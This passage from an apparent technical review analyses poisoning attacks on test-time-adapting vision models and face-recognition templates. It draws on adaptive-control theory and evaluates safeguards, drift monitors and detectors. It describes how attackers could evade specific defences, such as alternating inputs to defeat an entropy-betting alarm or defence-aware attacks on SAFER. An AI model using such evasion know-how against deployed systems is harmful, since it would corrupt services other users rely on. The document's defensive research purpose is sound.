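| Tent, CIFAR-10-C | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 81.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Tent, CIFAR-100-C | 68.1% | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-100-C | 65.9% | 50.7% | 61.7% |

Iftee and colleagues found that CoTTA lost more accuracy than Tent, whereas Su and colleagues had found the opposite. Iftee and colleagues attribute CoTTA's larger loss to the larger number of parameters it updates. In the last column, the devices never share their models, so poison on one can't reach another, yet CoTTA's accuracy on honest devices still fell by three to four points. Something else must have differed between the runs, which casts doubt on that explanation. If that difference had the same effect when models were combined, the poison itself lowered CoTTA's accuracy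 by about 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 on CIFAR-100-C, much the same as for Tent. CoTTA still did much worse here than in the tests by Su and colleagues, perhaps because the server's averaging passes on whole sets of changed parameters.

The experiments support Cong and colleagues' call for caution more than their general verdict. Tent, RPL, TTT and a fresh DUA model are easy to damage, and the right kind of poison can harm most of the other methods too. Knowing which method is running helps an attacker choose the poison, but Hoang and colleagues' attack raised the error of all seven methods they tested without that knowledge. However, CoTTA resisted most of the attacks tried on a single model, and no one has yet shown lasting damage that unpoisoned images fail to repair.

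### Predictions and outcomes

The most general prediction from control theory was that the number of false inputs an attacker needs depends strongly on how fast the estimator adapts and how much genuine information it has. Hoang and colleagues varied the speed of a simple method similar to CoTTA and found that slower updates steadily reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The warm-up tests of TTT varied the amount of genuine data, and 5,000 genuine images reduced the damage from the next 100 poisoned ones by more than a third. Both results agree with the prediction, although neither experiment counted how many inputs the attacker needed to cause a fixed amount of damage.

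The evidence on batch size is less clear. When Hoang and colleagues enlarged the attacker's batches beyond 64 images, the damage after the same number of rounds hardly grew. An attacker who fills every batch therefore needs roughly four times as many images to do the same damage when batches are four times as large, as the gradient calculation predicts. In the federated tests, reducing the batch from 200 images to ten, with the same total number of images, lowered Tent's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10-C from 78.2% to 71.1%. The calculation also predicts a drop here, but small batches give noisier statistics even without an attack, so poison may not explain all of it.

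| Prediction | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower adaptation and more honest data reduce the damage from the same poison | Confirmed | Slower updates under the attack by Hoang and colleagues; TTT after 5,000 honest images |
| Ten poisoned images shift a fresh DUA model's statistics about eleven times as far as a warmed-up one's | Untested | Cong and colleagues measured accuracy, not the statistics |
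| DUA's damage fades at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the attack | Confirmed in outline | After 500 honest images, accuracy was almost the same for 50 and 500 poisoned ones |
| With a running average, the poisoned share sets the long-run damage and the weight sets only the speed | Half tested | DUA's accuracy fell as the share rose, but nobody varied the weight |
| For gradient methods, the number of poisoned images grows with batch size divided by learning rate | Partly confirmed | Damage per round levelled off above 64 images; learning rate not varied in the same test |
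| Recomputed batch statistics recover in the first batch without poison | Untested | Follows from the method, which stores nothing between batches |
| Entropy minimisation has a tipping point beyond which honest images make things worse | Contradicted so far | Tent recovered in the tests by Cong and colleagues, though its error grew faster than the poisoned share in those by Su and colleagues |
| A burst of poison does more harm than the same amount spread out | Confirmed, but a small effect | 13 of 15 comparisons by Su and colleagues |
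| A sequence planned as a whole needs fewer images | Untested | No attack planned more than one batch ahead |
| Similar classes merge first and are easier to confuse | Partly confirmed | Victim classes merged with the class the model already confused them with most; nobody compared counts |
| With Adam, poison does more harm after a long run of confident predictions | Untested | Nobody varied the quiet period |

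## Tests of safeguards: limits on adaptation, resets and monitoring

CoTTA and ROID resisted most of the attacks in the previous section, and both keep the model close to its earlier weights. Control engineers have restrained adaptive controllers in similar ways since the 1980s and have proved what some of these restraints guarantee. The evidence for such restraints in vision models is mostly benchmark scores.

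### Five remedies for drift

A typical adaptive controller changes its estimate θ̂ by the rule

dθ̂/dt = γeφ

where e is the error that drives the learning, φ is the regressor and γ sets the speed. Engineers have five standard remedies for parameter drift:

- Leakage, also called σ-modification, adds a pull towards a chosen value θ₀, so that dθ̂/dt = γeφ − σ(θ̂ − θ₀). If the push γeφ never exceeds G, the estimate ends up within G/σ of θ₀.
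- A dead zone switches the learning off while the error is smaller than some limit η.
- Projection keeps the estimate inside an allowed set. At the edge of the set, the controller discards any part of the change that points outward.
- Normalisation divides the change by 1 + φ'φ. An error e can then move the estimate no faster than γ|e|/2, however large the regressor.
- Added excitation leaves the rule alone and mixes a varying test signal into the command, so that genuine data can correct the drift.

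The earlier drift example shows how differently limits on adaptation, resets and monitoring work. In that example, a constant false reading of 0.5 pushed the gain k past its stability limit of 16.2.

| Safeguard | New rule for dk/dt | Result of a long attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | γy² | k passes 16.2 after about 470 seconds |
| Leakage | γy² − 0.01k | k settles at 7.0 |
| Dead zone | γy², but only while y is beyond ±0.05 | k stops at 11 |
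| Projection | γy², with k capped at 10 | k stops at 10 |
| Normalisation | γy²/(1 + y²) | k passes 16.2 at almost the same time |

Normalisation fails because the measured output y is small while the gain drifts, so dividing by 1 + y² changes almost nothing. Normalisation is more useful against errors that grow with the signals, such as those from fast dynamics omitted from the design. Adding excitation would make this controller worse, because its gain rises whenever the output moves.

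The three safeguards that work all depend on a number someone chose in advance. A false reading above 1.9 would defeat this amount of leakage, and one above 0.76 would defeat this dead zone. The cap works against a false reading of any size, but the engineer has to know that a gain of 10 is safe. If the machine changed and needed a gain of 12, the cap would prevent the controller from stabilising it.

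Leakage can also destabilise the machine when every reading is genuine. Once the output is near zero, there is too little error to hold the gain up, so it leaks below 1 and the machine becomes unstable again. The output then grows until the gain recovers. If the gain has fallen to k₀, this burst peaks at about (1 − k₀)/√γ, or at most 0.32 here. Later bursts shrink, and the output settles at about 0.032 instead of zero. The engineer could prevent the bursts by making the gain leak towards a safe value, but would have to know such a value.

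### What the proofs guarantee

Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, compared the dead zone and projection on an unstable system with one state and one unknown parameter. They measured the worst case by adding the peak output, peak control action and peak rate of change of the control action. With the unmodified rule, this total has no upper limit, however small the disturbance.

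A dead zone keeps every signal bounded and brings the output into the zone, provided that the disturbance stays below a limit the designer knows. It reduces accuracy, because the output typically stops somewhere in the zone even if the disturbance disappears. Projection instead requires the designer to know a limit on the unknown parameter. It keeps every signal bounded under any bounded disturbance and brings the output to zero when there is no disturbance, but an arbitrarily small disturbance can prevent that convergence.

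Neither projection nor a dead zone is better in general. Sanei and French proved that projection becomes arbitrarily worse than a dead zone as the designer's limit on the parameter grows more cautious. The reverse holds for a very cautious limit on the disturbance, if the parameter is uncertain enough. A designer who assumes enormous disturbances to guard against attack can therefore end up with a worse controller.

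These proofs cover every disturbance within the stated limit, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the design. They also cover a constant false reading on a linear machine, because it acts on the reported output like a disturbance, as in the drift example. But the guarantee then applies to the reported output, not the true one. In the worked example, leakage, the dead zone and projection all keep the loop stable but leave the true output at least 0.5 away from where the operator wants it.

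Newer designs need less prior knowledge. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) state in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* that, of the usual changes to the update law, only leakage needs no known limit on the parameter, and that a dead zone alone works only for a limited range of disturbances and starting states. Sanei and French's proof does not limit the starting state, but it covers only their simple machine.

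Karafyllis and Krstic combined a dead zone with damping that strengthens as a single adjustable gain rises. They proved that their controller brings the machine's state down to a level the designer chooses, without drift, even when no limits on the disturbance or the parameters are known. The sign of each input's effect must be known, the whole state must be measured, and disturbances must enter where the control action could cancel them. The gain rises while the state is outside the dead zone and never falls, so a short run of large false readings could leave it permanently high, even though the proof rules out endless growth.

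Added excitation protects an estimator in a different way. In the earlier case with φ = 0.05, false readings of up to 0.1 could shift the estimate by 2. If a test signal makes φ alternate between 0.2 and −0.2, the largest possible shift falls to 0.5. A constant false reading then does almost nothing, because its effects cancel from one step to the next, so the attacker has to vary the false reading with the test signal. However, the test signal also makes control worse. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this dilemma to Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control, which holds that a controller must both probe the machine and act cautiously, and that too much of either interferes with the other.

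### Restraints on a vision model's weights

Vision researchers arrived at similar restraints, usually to stop models from degrading on long streams. Su and colleagues tested four of them against their own attacks:

- Random restoration resets each weight to its original value with a probability of 1% at each update. On average this is leakage. A steady push can't move a weight, on average, further than about 99 updates' worth.
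- An averaged teacher is a second copy of the model, made of 99.9% of its own previous weights and 0.1% of the current model's at each update. The model learns from the teacher's predictions, which has an effect like lowering the gain.
- A confidence threshold excludes uncertain images from the updates. With ten classes, the threshold they used admits an image only if the model is about 98% sure of its class.
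- Training on altered copies requires the model to give matching predictions for an image and a modified version of it.

They added these to plain entropy minimisation, the core of Tent, and measured the error rate on unpoisoned CIFAR-10-C images. An unadapted model had an error rate of 43.8%.

| Safeguards | Error under confident poison | Error under uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
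| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, altered copies and averaged teacher | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The paper's table doesn't mark entropy minimisation as active in the last row, although according to the text every run builds on it. The high error under uncertain poison suggests that entropy minimisation was active.

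The threshold differs from a dead zone in what it excludes. A dead zone discards small errors, whereas the threshold discards uncertain inputs and can still admit inputs that the model classifies confidently but wrongly. Very confident images also produce small entropy gradients, so a dead zone on the gradient would discard many of the images that the threshold admits.

The results fit this distinction. The threshold halved the error under uncertain poison but reduced it by only eight points under confident poison, leaving the model worse than one that never adapts. Su and colleagues had designed the confident poison to pass such thresholds. They also strengthened the attack of Cong and colleagues by using a copy of the running model. This change raised Tent's error from 33.8% to 38.8% but lowered that of EATA, which has a threshold, from 23.4% to 21.4%. Su and colleagues suspect that the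 poison had become too uncertain to pass the threshold.

The other three safeguards had an easier test, because neither kind of poison targeted them. The trigger attack by Nguyen and Nguyen showed that an attacker who accounts for altered copies can recover part of the lost success against CoTTA, which uses three of these four safeguards. The experiment also can't rank the safeguards, because Su and colleagues added them in one fixed order. By the time they added the averaged teacher, only four points were left to gain under confident poison.

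The test may also have been too short to show slow drift. If each batch holds 200 images, the benchmark's 150,000 images make 750 batches, after which the original weights still make up almost half of the teacher. A lower gain in a running average only delays the effect of a persistent attack, and the same may be true here.

The paper doesn't report how much each combination raises error without an attack. The increase was probably small on this benchmark, since the three-part defence under attack came within half a percentage point of Tent's normal error of 19.7%. Restoration should raise error more when the stream differs greatly from the training data, because it keeps pulling the model back towards weights that suit that data.

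Restoration can also be too weak to undo a collapse. In the earlier two-parameter example, the model came to assign both classes to A, and honest images kept it there. Suppose that after every image each parameter moves a tenth of the way back to its starting value. Updates from the honest images still outweigh the restoration, and the model never recognises class B again. If the parameters move a fifth of the way back, the model recovers within ten images, and a full reset repairs it immediately.

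### Sturdier batch statistics

None of these restraints protects against poison that acts through the mean and variance of a shared batch. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu and colleagues used the same kind of blend as Schneider and colleagues, with a weight τ on the training statistics:

μ = τ·μ(training) + (1 − τ)·μ(batch)

and likewise for the variance. With τ = 0 the model uses only the batch, and with τ = 1 only the training data. (A sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the results match the formula.)

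In the earlier example, ten extreme images in a batch of 200 shrank a victim's feature from 1 to about 0.2. With τ = 0.6, and training statistics that match the unpoisoned images, it would shrink only to 0.47. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6, so this much protection had little effect on it.

Wu and colleagues also noticed that the attack distorted the later layers most, so they made the last few layers use only training statistics. This lowered accuracy by up to about two points. With both measures in place, 20 poisoned images in a batch of 200 succeeded about half the time against an ordinary model, down from every time. They acknowledge that an attacker who sends more images may still succeed.

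Adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered images before deployment, also helped. It cut the success rate of attacks with eight poisoned images by about 80%, but attacks with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The models kept their accuracy on ImageNet-C, though adversarial training sometimes lowers accuracy. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) reports a different test in which an adversarially trained model classified 62% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95% for a normally trained one.

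MedBN, Park and colleagues' defence, bases the statistics on the median instead of the mean. In the example with ten extreme images, the mean moves by 0.5 but the median by only about 0.07. The variance needs similar treatment, or the extreme values would still shrink the feature. A median can resist extreme values only while most of the images are clean, which may be why MedBN did so little against Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker, who supplied half of each batch.

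Koziak and Guo tested Tent with MedBN on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the attacker altered every image, average accuracy was 25.0% with MedBN and 27.8% without it. This is little evidence of how well MedBN works in its intended use, where most images are unaltered. Without an attack, MedBN lowered average accuracy from 85.4% to 83.8%.

### Pooling several views of each image

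Koziak and Guo's own defence, called SAFER, gives the model five views of each image: the original and four randomly altered copies. Every copy goes through a blur or a filter that removes fine detail, since adversarial changes often depend on it. The program measures how closely each view's features match the others' across the batch, drops the view that matches least, and averages the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to closer matches. Tent or another adaptation method then updates the model using this pooled prediction.

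The attacker prepared the altered images on a stand-in model, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table gives Tent's average accuracy on PACS.

| Protection | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Plain average of the five views | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

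JPEG compression accounts for most of the large gain over unprotected Tent. Choosing which views to trust adds only three points over plain averaging, and only when every image is attacked.

The measure also differs from the one Su and colleagues used because it includes the attacked images. It therefore combines resistance to ordinary adversarial examples with resistance to poisoning. A defence that cleans an image before the model learns from it should help with both, but these figures don't measure how much the defence protects other users.

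Koziak and Guo also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker computes each change to the image by averaging over random alterations like those SAFER makes. On the paintings in PACS, Tent with SAFER had 73% accuracy under the ordinary attack. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 13–18% when the attacker sampled one alteration per step, and to 6–7% when the attacker sampled eight. The choice of pooling rule made almost no difference. SAFER therefore protects against attackers who haven't planned for it, but does little against one who has and can compute gradients through the deployed model.

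The accuracy lost in normal use depends on the data. Koziak and Guo put the loss at one or two points on PACS and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, but some of their own results show larger losses. On VLCS, Tent lost about five points on two of the four collections, and pseudo-labelling lost nearly 15 on one. Each image also takes about five times as much computation.

### Betting against the model's confidence

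An operator who can't prevent an attack may still be able to detect it and reset the model. The chi-square and cumulative alarms used for controllers check predictions against a measured output, which an adapting vision model doesn't have. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) monitors the entropy of the model's predictions instead.

Before deployment, the operator records the entropies of the original model's predictions on unlabelled images like those in training. For each new image, the program computes u, the fraction of those recorded entropies that lie below the new one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the average of u isn't 0.5:

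money(j) = money(j−1) · (1 + ε(j)·(u(j) − 0.5))

It sets the stake ε(j), between −2 and 2, using only earlier images. If the average is 0.5, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% false-alarm rate per reading, because it covers the whole run.

The test detects larger changes sooner. If the average of u rises to 0.6, a well-chosen stake reaches 100 units after roughly 80 images. If the average rises only to 0.51, this takes nearly 8,000 images. A collapsed model that is certain about everything would have u close to 0 for every image. At the maximum stake, the money would then double with each image and pass 100 units after seven.

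The weakness is that the test checks only the average. Suppose an attacker alternates images with u near 0 and u near 1. With a constant stake, each pair multiplies the money by

(1 + ε/2)(1 − ε/2) = 1 − ε²/4

so the test loses money while the model receives a stream that looks nothing like the original.

Bar and colleagues also use the bets to adapt the model. Their method, POEM, trains the model to match its entropies to the recorded ones, whereas Tent only lowers them. With a stake of 1, for example, an image at u = 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, so the model becomes slightly more confident. With a stake of −1, an image at u = 0.2 gets a target of 0.28, so the model becomes less confident. Because POEM can raise entropy as well as lower it, collapse into certainty should be much less likely than under entropy minimisation.

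It doesn't identify the correct class, though. A model that swapped two classes could have exactly the same entropies as before. The version that Bar and colleagues used in their experiments also skips images with uncertain predictions and gives the most weight to those with confident ones, so images that are confidently misclassified pass this filter as they pass other thresholds.

POEM does not seem to weaken adaptation on benign data. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, which has no batch normalisation, from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 62.2% for Tent. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, it maintained the model's accuracy and changed its parameters very little.

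POEM assumes that new images are altered versions of the kind the model trained on, with the same mix of classes. A different mix can cause unnecessary adaptation, so an attacker might trigger it with ordinary pictures of one class. Bar and colleagues tested POEM on natural changes in the images, not against an attacker trying to pass its test.

The adaptation also weakens the alarm, because evidence of a change stops accumulating as the model's entropies come to match the recorded ones. Running the test on a frozen copy of the original model would avoid this but, as with controllers, harmless changes such as fog would then set off the alarm too.

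### Resets and estimates of the error

Bar and colleagues suggest using their test to decide when to reset a model. SAR already uses a simpler trigger, restoring the model's original weights when average entropy falls too low. This suits models that collapse into overly certain predictions, but poisoned data that makes a model uncertain would probably not set it off.

Regular resets limit how long any damage can last, and they work without detecting an attack. For Tent, they may sacrifice little accuracy, because they remove only what it has learned. In the original CIFAR-10-C tests, that learning lowered error by just three percentage points more than recomputing normalization statistics alone. But resets do not protect against poison in the current batch, and the attacker can begin again after each one.

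Entropy is only a stand-in for what the operator cares about, which is the error rate. Risk monitoring estimates the error rate itself with a confidence sequence, a running interval that contains the true average at every moment of the run with a chosen probability. A simple version for n randomly chosen, labelled images has a half-width of

√(ln(2/αₙ)/(2n)), with αₙ = 6α/(π²n²)

where α is the chance that the interval is ever wrong. The alarm sounds when the whole interval lies above the acceptable error. With α = 0.05, the half-width is 26 percentage points after 100 labels, 9.5 after 1,000 and 3.4 after 10,000.

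About 100 labels would therefore be enough to detect the attack by Su and colleagues that raised Tent's error to 73.9%. Their attack with 10% poison, which raised it to 39.2%, would take about 250 labels to detect. Both estimates are for an operator who knows the normal error, has correct labels and starts monitoring when the attack begins. Starting much earlier would delay the alarm, because the lower error from before the attack would bring down the average.

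Without labels, the monitor has to estimate errors indirectly, for example from the share of uncertain predictions. Its interval is then valid for the error only if uncertainty and error keep the relationship they had when the operator calibrated the monitor. Poisoned inputs that the model classifies with confidence can break that relationship, and a collapsed model would then appear to have improved. None of the poisoning experiments described earlier included a monitor of this kind, so they didn't test how well it works against a deliberate attacker. A few hundred labels from people the attacker can't influence would give a vision service an independent check, as an untouched sensor does for a controller. Checking against these labels would slow benign adaptation only when a false alarm led to a reset, but the labelling would be a continuing expense.

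## Records of adaptive systems in use

Adaptive controllers have flown aircraft and cancelled echoes on telephone lines, and phones have updated the stored images they use to recognise their owners. Records of these systems show how they behave outside a simulation but contain little evidence about attackers. Electrical arcing disturbed the aircraft, ordinary signals disrupted the telephone lines, and the poisoning of face recognition was an experiment on photographs.

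### The X-15-3 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The controller's gain set how strongly the control surfaces responded when the plane rotated faster or slower than the pilot had commanded. The right gain varied greatly within a flight, because the surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of the climb and regained their power on the way down.

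The MH-96 didn't estimate a model of the plane, so it wasn't a self-tuning controller in the strict sense. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate and lowered it when the oscillation became too large. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, describe the signal that drove the gain as

|filtered control signal| − set level

where the filter passes the frequencies at which instability would first appear. Noise at those frequencies looks like oscillation and lowers the gain, while anything that hides a real oscillation lets the gain rise too far.

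NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), which covers all 65 flights with the controller, records gains that went too low and too high in flight. In one case, electrical noise lowered the gains so much that the pilot switched from automatic to manual thruster control. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose past its limit and the plane was briefly uncontrollable in roll. The gain also drifted too high when the plane was hardly moving, which caused brief shaking, similar to bursting, once it moved again.

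Pilots usually didn't notice when the gain was wrong, and they generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers. As with Åström's regulator, good control was only weak evidence that the adapted values were right.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident in which crew were lost on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The sequence below comes from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

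| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the plane at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the plane's electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | The pilot begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:32:28 | The pilot reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | The pilot switches to direct control of the thrusters |
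| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | The pilot reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The plane leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The plane starts to break up |

Managers hadn't required environmental tests of the experiment, because they didn't consider it critical to the flight.

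### How much was the controller's fault?

Dydek and colleagues had no recorded data from the crash, so they built a simulation of the plane and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, went into a spin and dived, and the adaptive gain began to oscillate. Unlike the real plane, the simulated one never recovered from the spin. They concluded that the failure had changed the plane's behaviour more than the MH-96 could adapt to.

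Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the simulated plane completed its flight despite the same failure. The new controller pulls its parameters back if they exceed a known limit, and it doesn't learn from errors caused by an actuator reaching the end of its travel. They claim that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have been safe. This goes too far, because they simulated only one kind of failure. The new controller also used more measurements and had a well-designed non-adaptive controller underneath, so the comparison doesn't isolate the adaptation rule. It also doesn't test resistance to false data, since the simulated fault weakened an actuator and left the sensor readings correct. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same team wrote more cautiously that the interplay between controller and aircraft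 "might have led to" the crash.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident, but that the loads from the MH-96's oscillations destroyed the plane. The oscillations began 44 seconds after the electrical disturbance ended, so the disturbance wasn't driving them directly. NASA's 1971 account attributes the final loss of control to saturation. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a large demand in one left no capacity for the other.

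Barshi and colleagues think the X-15 flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think the oscillations probably wouldn't have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, write that electrical and instrument failures also affected the pilot's decisions.

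The crash therefore shows that an adaptive controller can turn a recoverable situation into a fatal one. The earlier flights are better evidence about parameter poisoning, because spurious signals did push the gain the wrong way in those flights.

### Bursting on telephone lines

Echo cancellers are a closer match to the estimators in the proofs. Part of the signal arriving on a telephone line leaks back towards the person who sent it. A canceller estimates this echo with an adaptive filter and subtracts it. As telephone companies started using cancellers on shorter circuits, long periods of good cancellation began to alternate with short bursts of wild oscillation. *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* (Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs, 1989) used simplified models to trace these bursts to an imbalance of excitation and to the filter's position inside a feedback loop.

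A rough calculation shows how these two causes combine. Let x be the signal from the far end, s the local speech, w the true strength of the echo and ŵ the canceller's estimate of it. The canceller sends back

e = (w − ŵ)x + s

Suppose the far end returns a fraction g of whatever it receives, so that x contains some of the local speech. If the two voices are unrelated and change slowly compared with the round trip, a filter that adjusts ŵ in proportion to e·x settles on average at

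ŵ = w + g·S/F

where S is the power of the local speech and F that of the far speaker's. The loop starts to oscillate once g²·S/F exceeds 1. With g = 0.3, that happens when the local speech is more than 11 times as powerful as the far speaker's, which is easily the case when one person talks and the other listens. The oscillation then supplies a strong signal that corrects ŵ, and the burst ends. The calculation also suggests why short circuits had the problem, since on them the returning signal still resembles what the local speaker is saying.

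Here a person's voice acts as false data, without anyone falsifying anything. The error grows as the genuine signal fades, as it did in Åström's small example. In *Practical adaptive hybrids with no bursting*, Wang (1993) proposed changes to the algorithm to prevent the bursts and tested them in simulations, including some of realistic circuits.

### Poisoning a stored face

The nearest case in vision is face recognition that updates itself. A neural network turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, and the system compares the list with a stored template made from the owner's earlier pictures. If the match is close enough, the system accepts the person and may add the new picture to the template to keep up with changes such as ageing or a new beard. The network's parameters don't change, so this isn't test-time adaptation in the usual sense, but accepted pictures affect later decisions.

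In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) asked whether an attacker could use these template updates to get their own face accepted alongside the owner's. The attacker presents a series of disguised faces that fall between their own and the owner's, each close enough to the current template for the system to accept it. Every accepted picture moves the boundary a little towards the attacker, until no disguise is needed. The attacker has a single photograph of the owner and knows the network and the matching rule, but not the template.

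Lovisotto and colleagues experimented on a type of function that phones already had, but they did not attack a product. They added the disguises digitally to photographs from a research collection. They tested three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, starting from templates of ten genuine pictures. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised pictures.

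The table shows their results for a system that compares each new face with the average of the template. It also gives the poison's share of that average, assuming the weights are spread evenly from the oldest picture to the newest.

| Poisoned pictures | Weighting of the template | Poison's share (calculated) | Success across the three networks (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 9% | 1–4% |
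| 1 | Favours recent pictures | 18% | 6–12% |
| 3 | Equal | 23% | 9–20% |
| 3 | Favours recent pictures | 45% | 55–86% |
| 10 | Equal | 50% | 77–97% |
| 10 | Favours recent pictures | 87% | 95–100% |

Attack success rises with the share in every row. Three poisoned pictures in a system that favours recent data were nearly as effective as ten in a system that weights all data equally. This is some of the most direct support for control theory's prediction that the number of false inputs an attack needs depends on how quickly the estimator discounts old data. The experiments on DUA did not test this prediction.

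The number of false pictures needed is also small because the template is small and the threshold is loose. Under Kloft and Laskov's bound, adding ten false pictures to ten genuine ones can move an equally weighted average by at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the acceptance radius. Where the attack succeeded, half of the attacker's pictures must therefore have been within about 1.7 radii of the owner's original average. If the template held 100 genuine pictures, moving the average the same distance would take at least 100 false ones.

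When the system compared a new face with the closest stored picture instead of the average, a single poisoned picture succeeded in 38–61% of cases with equal weights, and in 86–98% when recent pictures counted for more. Under this rule, a false picture can produce a match however many genuine pictures are stored. With a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the owner's pictures, favouring recent pictures helped the attacker after three injections but not after ten.

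The attack depended heavily on knowledge of the network. When the attacker prepared the disguises on a different network, success after ten pictures fell to between 5% and 30%. In most of the failures, no disguised picture passed the acceptance threshold, so the poisoning never began. Even these attackers had an advantage, because Lovisotto and colleagues tuned the choice of disguise on the target system, using other people's faces.

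The owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because the system rejected genuine pictures hardly more often than before. In an earlier experiment with a smaller template that discarded old pictures, the system had rejected the owner more than 90% of the time after ten poisoned pictures.

### Detecting a steady push

Lovisotto and colleagues' detection method relies on poisoned pictures all pulling the template the same way. For each update, the program finds the direction from the new picture to the template's average and computes the cosine of the angle between that direction and the previous one. It raises an alarm if the two directions are too similar. The method resembles the long-memory test on signed residuals described earlier.

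The detection method caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned picture. At the setting where missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, both rates were between 5% and 8%, depending on the network. The rates rose to 11–15% for owners who sometimes wore glasses or sunglasses, because glasses also shift a face consistently in one direction.

These results are for the system that compares faces with the average, where the attacker still had less than a 6% chance of acceptance when the alarm sounded. If the system uses the closest stored picture, an alarm at the second poisoned picture often comes too late, because the first one has already let the attacker in. False alarms could also be a nuisance, since at a rate of 8%, a phone that updated its template 50 times a day would discard about four genuine updates. The method compares consecutive updates, so an owner who unlocked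 the phone between two poisoned pictures might hide the pattern.

### What is in service, and what silence would mean

According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Apple's Face ID and Touch ID were both updating their templates in 2019. Face ID could do so after a successful unlock, or after it rejected a face and the user promptly entered the correct passcode. Microsoft's Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password before every update, an independent check that most adapting vision models lack.

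It is much harder to say how many services run methods such as Tent or DUA on live images. The poisoning experiments on those methods used benchmark images, so they do not show how widely the methods are deployed.

Even if nobody had ever reported a poisoned vision service, that would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose attackers poison a fraction p of n similar services, and each poisoning has a probability q of being noticed and reported. If there are no reports, one can be 95% confident only that p is below about

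3/(n·q)

With 300 services and perfect reporting, the limit is 1%. If only one poisoning in twenty is reported, the limit rises to 20%. If the number of services is unknown, the limit cannot be calculated.

The value of q is probably low, because operators can't see accuracy fall and benign images often repair the damage. NASA could study the X-15-3 for decades because its engineers had recorded gains, commands and control-surface movements. Operators of a vision service would need similar records of its inputs and parameters to establish afterwards that someone had poisoned it. A lack of reports also doesn't show that a system is robust, since attackers may have had no reason to target it.

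### Real conditions and benchmark conditions

How far the benchmark results apply to a product depends on how that product handles inputs. The face-recognition system in the last column works as Lovisotto and colleagues modelled it.

| | Shared-batch experiments | Experiments on lasting damage | Face template on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares a batch | Attacker and victim, usually among 200 images | Varies; poison often fills whole batches | Nobody, since the phone checks one face at a time |
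| Attacker's share of the inputs | Usually 2.5–50% of a batch | From 10% to the whole stream | Everything while holding the phone, otherwise nothing |
| What persists | Mostly nothing beyond the batch | Weights or running statistics | Stored pictures |
| What resets it | The next batch | Usually nothing during the test | The owner enrolling again |

Shared-batch attacks are impossible on the phone, but it is a good setting for lasting ones. The attacker needs only a few minutes of uninterrupted access for each picture, and the change can last until the owner enrols again, which they have no reason to do if the attack is stealthy. However, the attacker may face a passcode after a few rejections and has to get the disguise past a real camera, whereas most benchmark attackers can set every pixel directly.

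An online service that accepts uploaded images would let attackers control the pixels of the images they submit. Whether they could affect other customers' results would depend on how the operator batches images, stores parameters and resets the model. If a car's vision model adapts only to images from the car's own camera, an attacker would have to change what the camera captures or break into the car's software.
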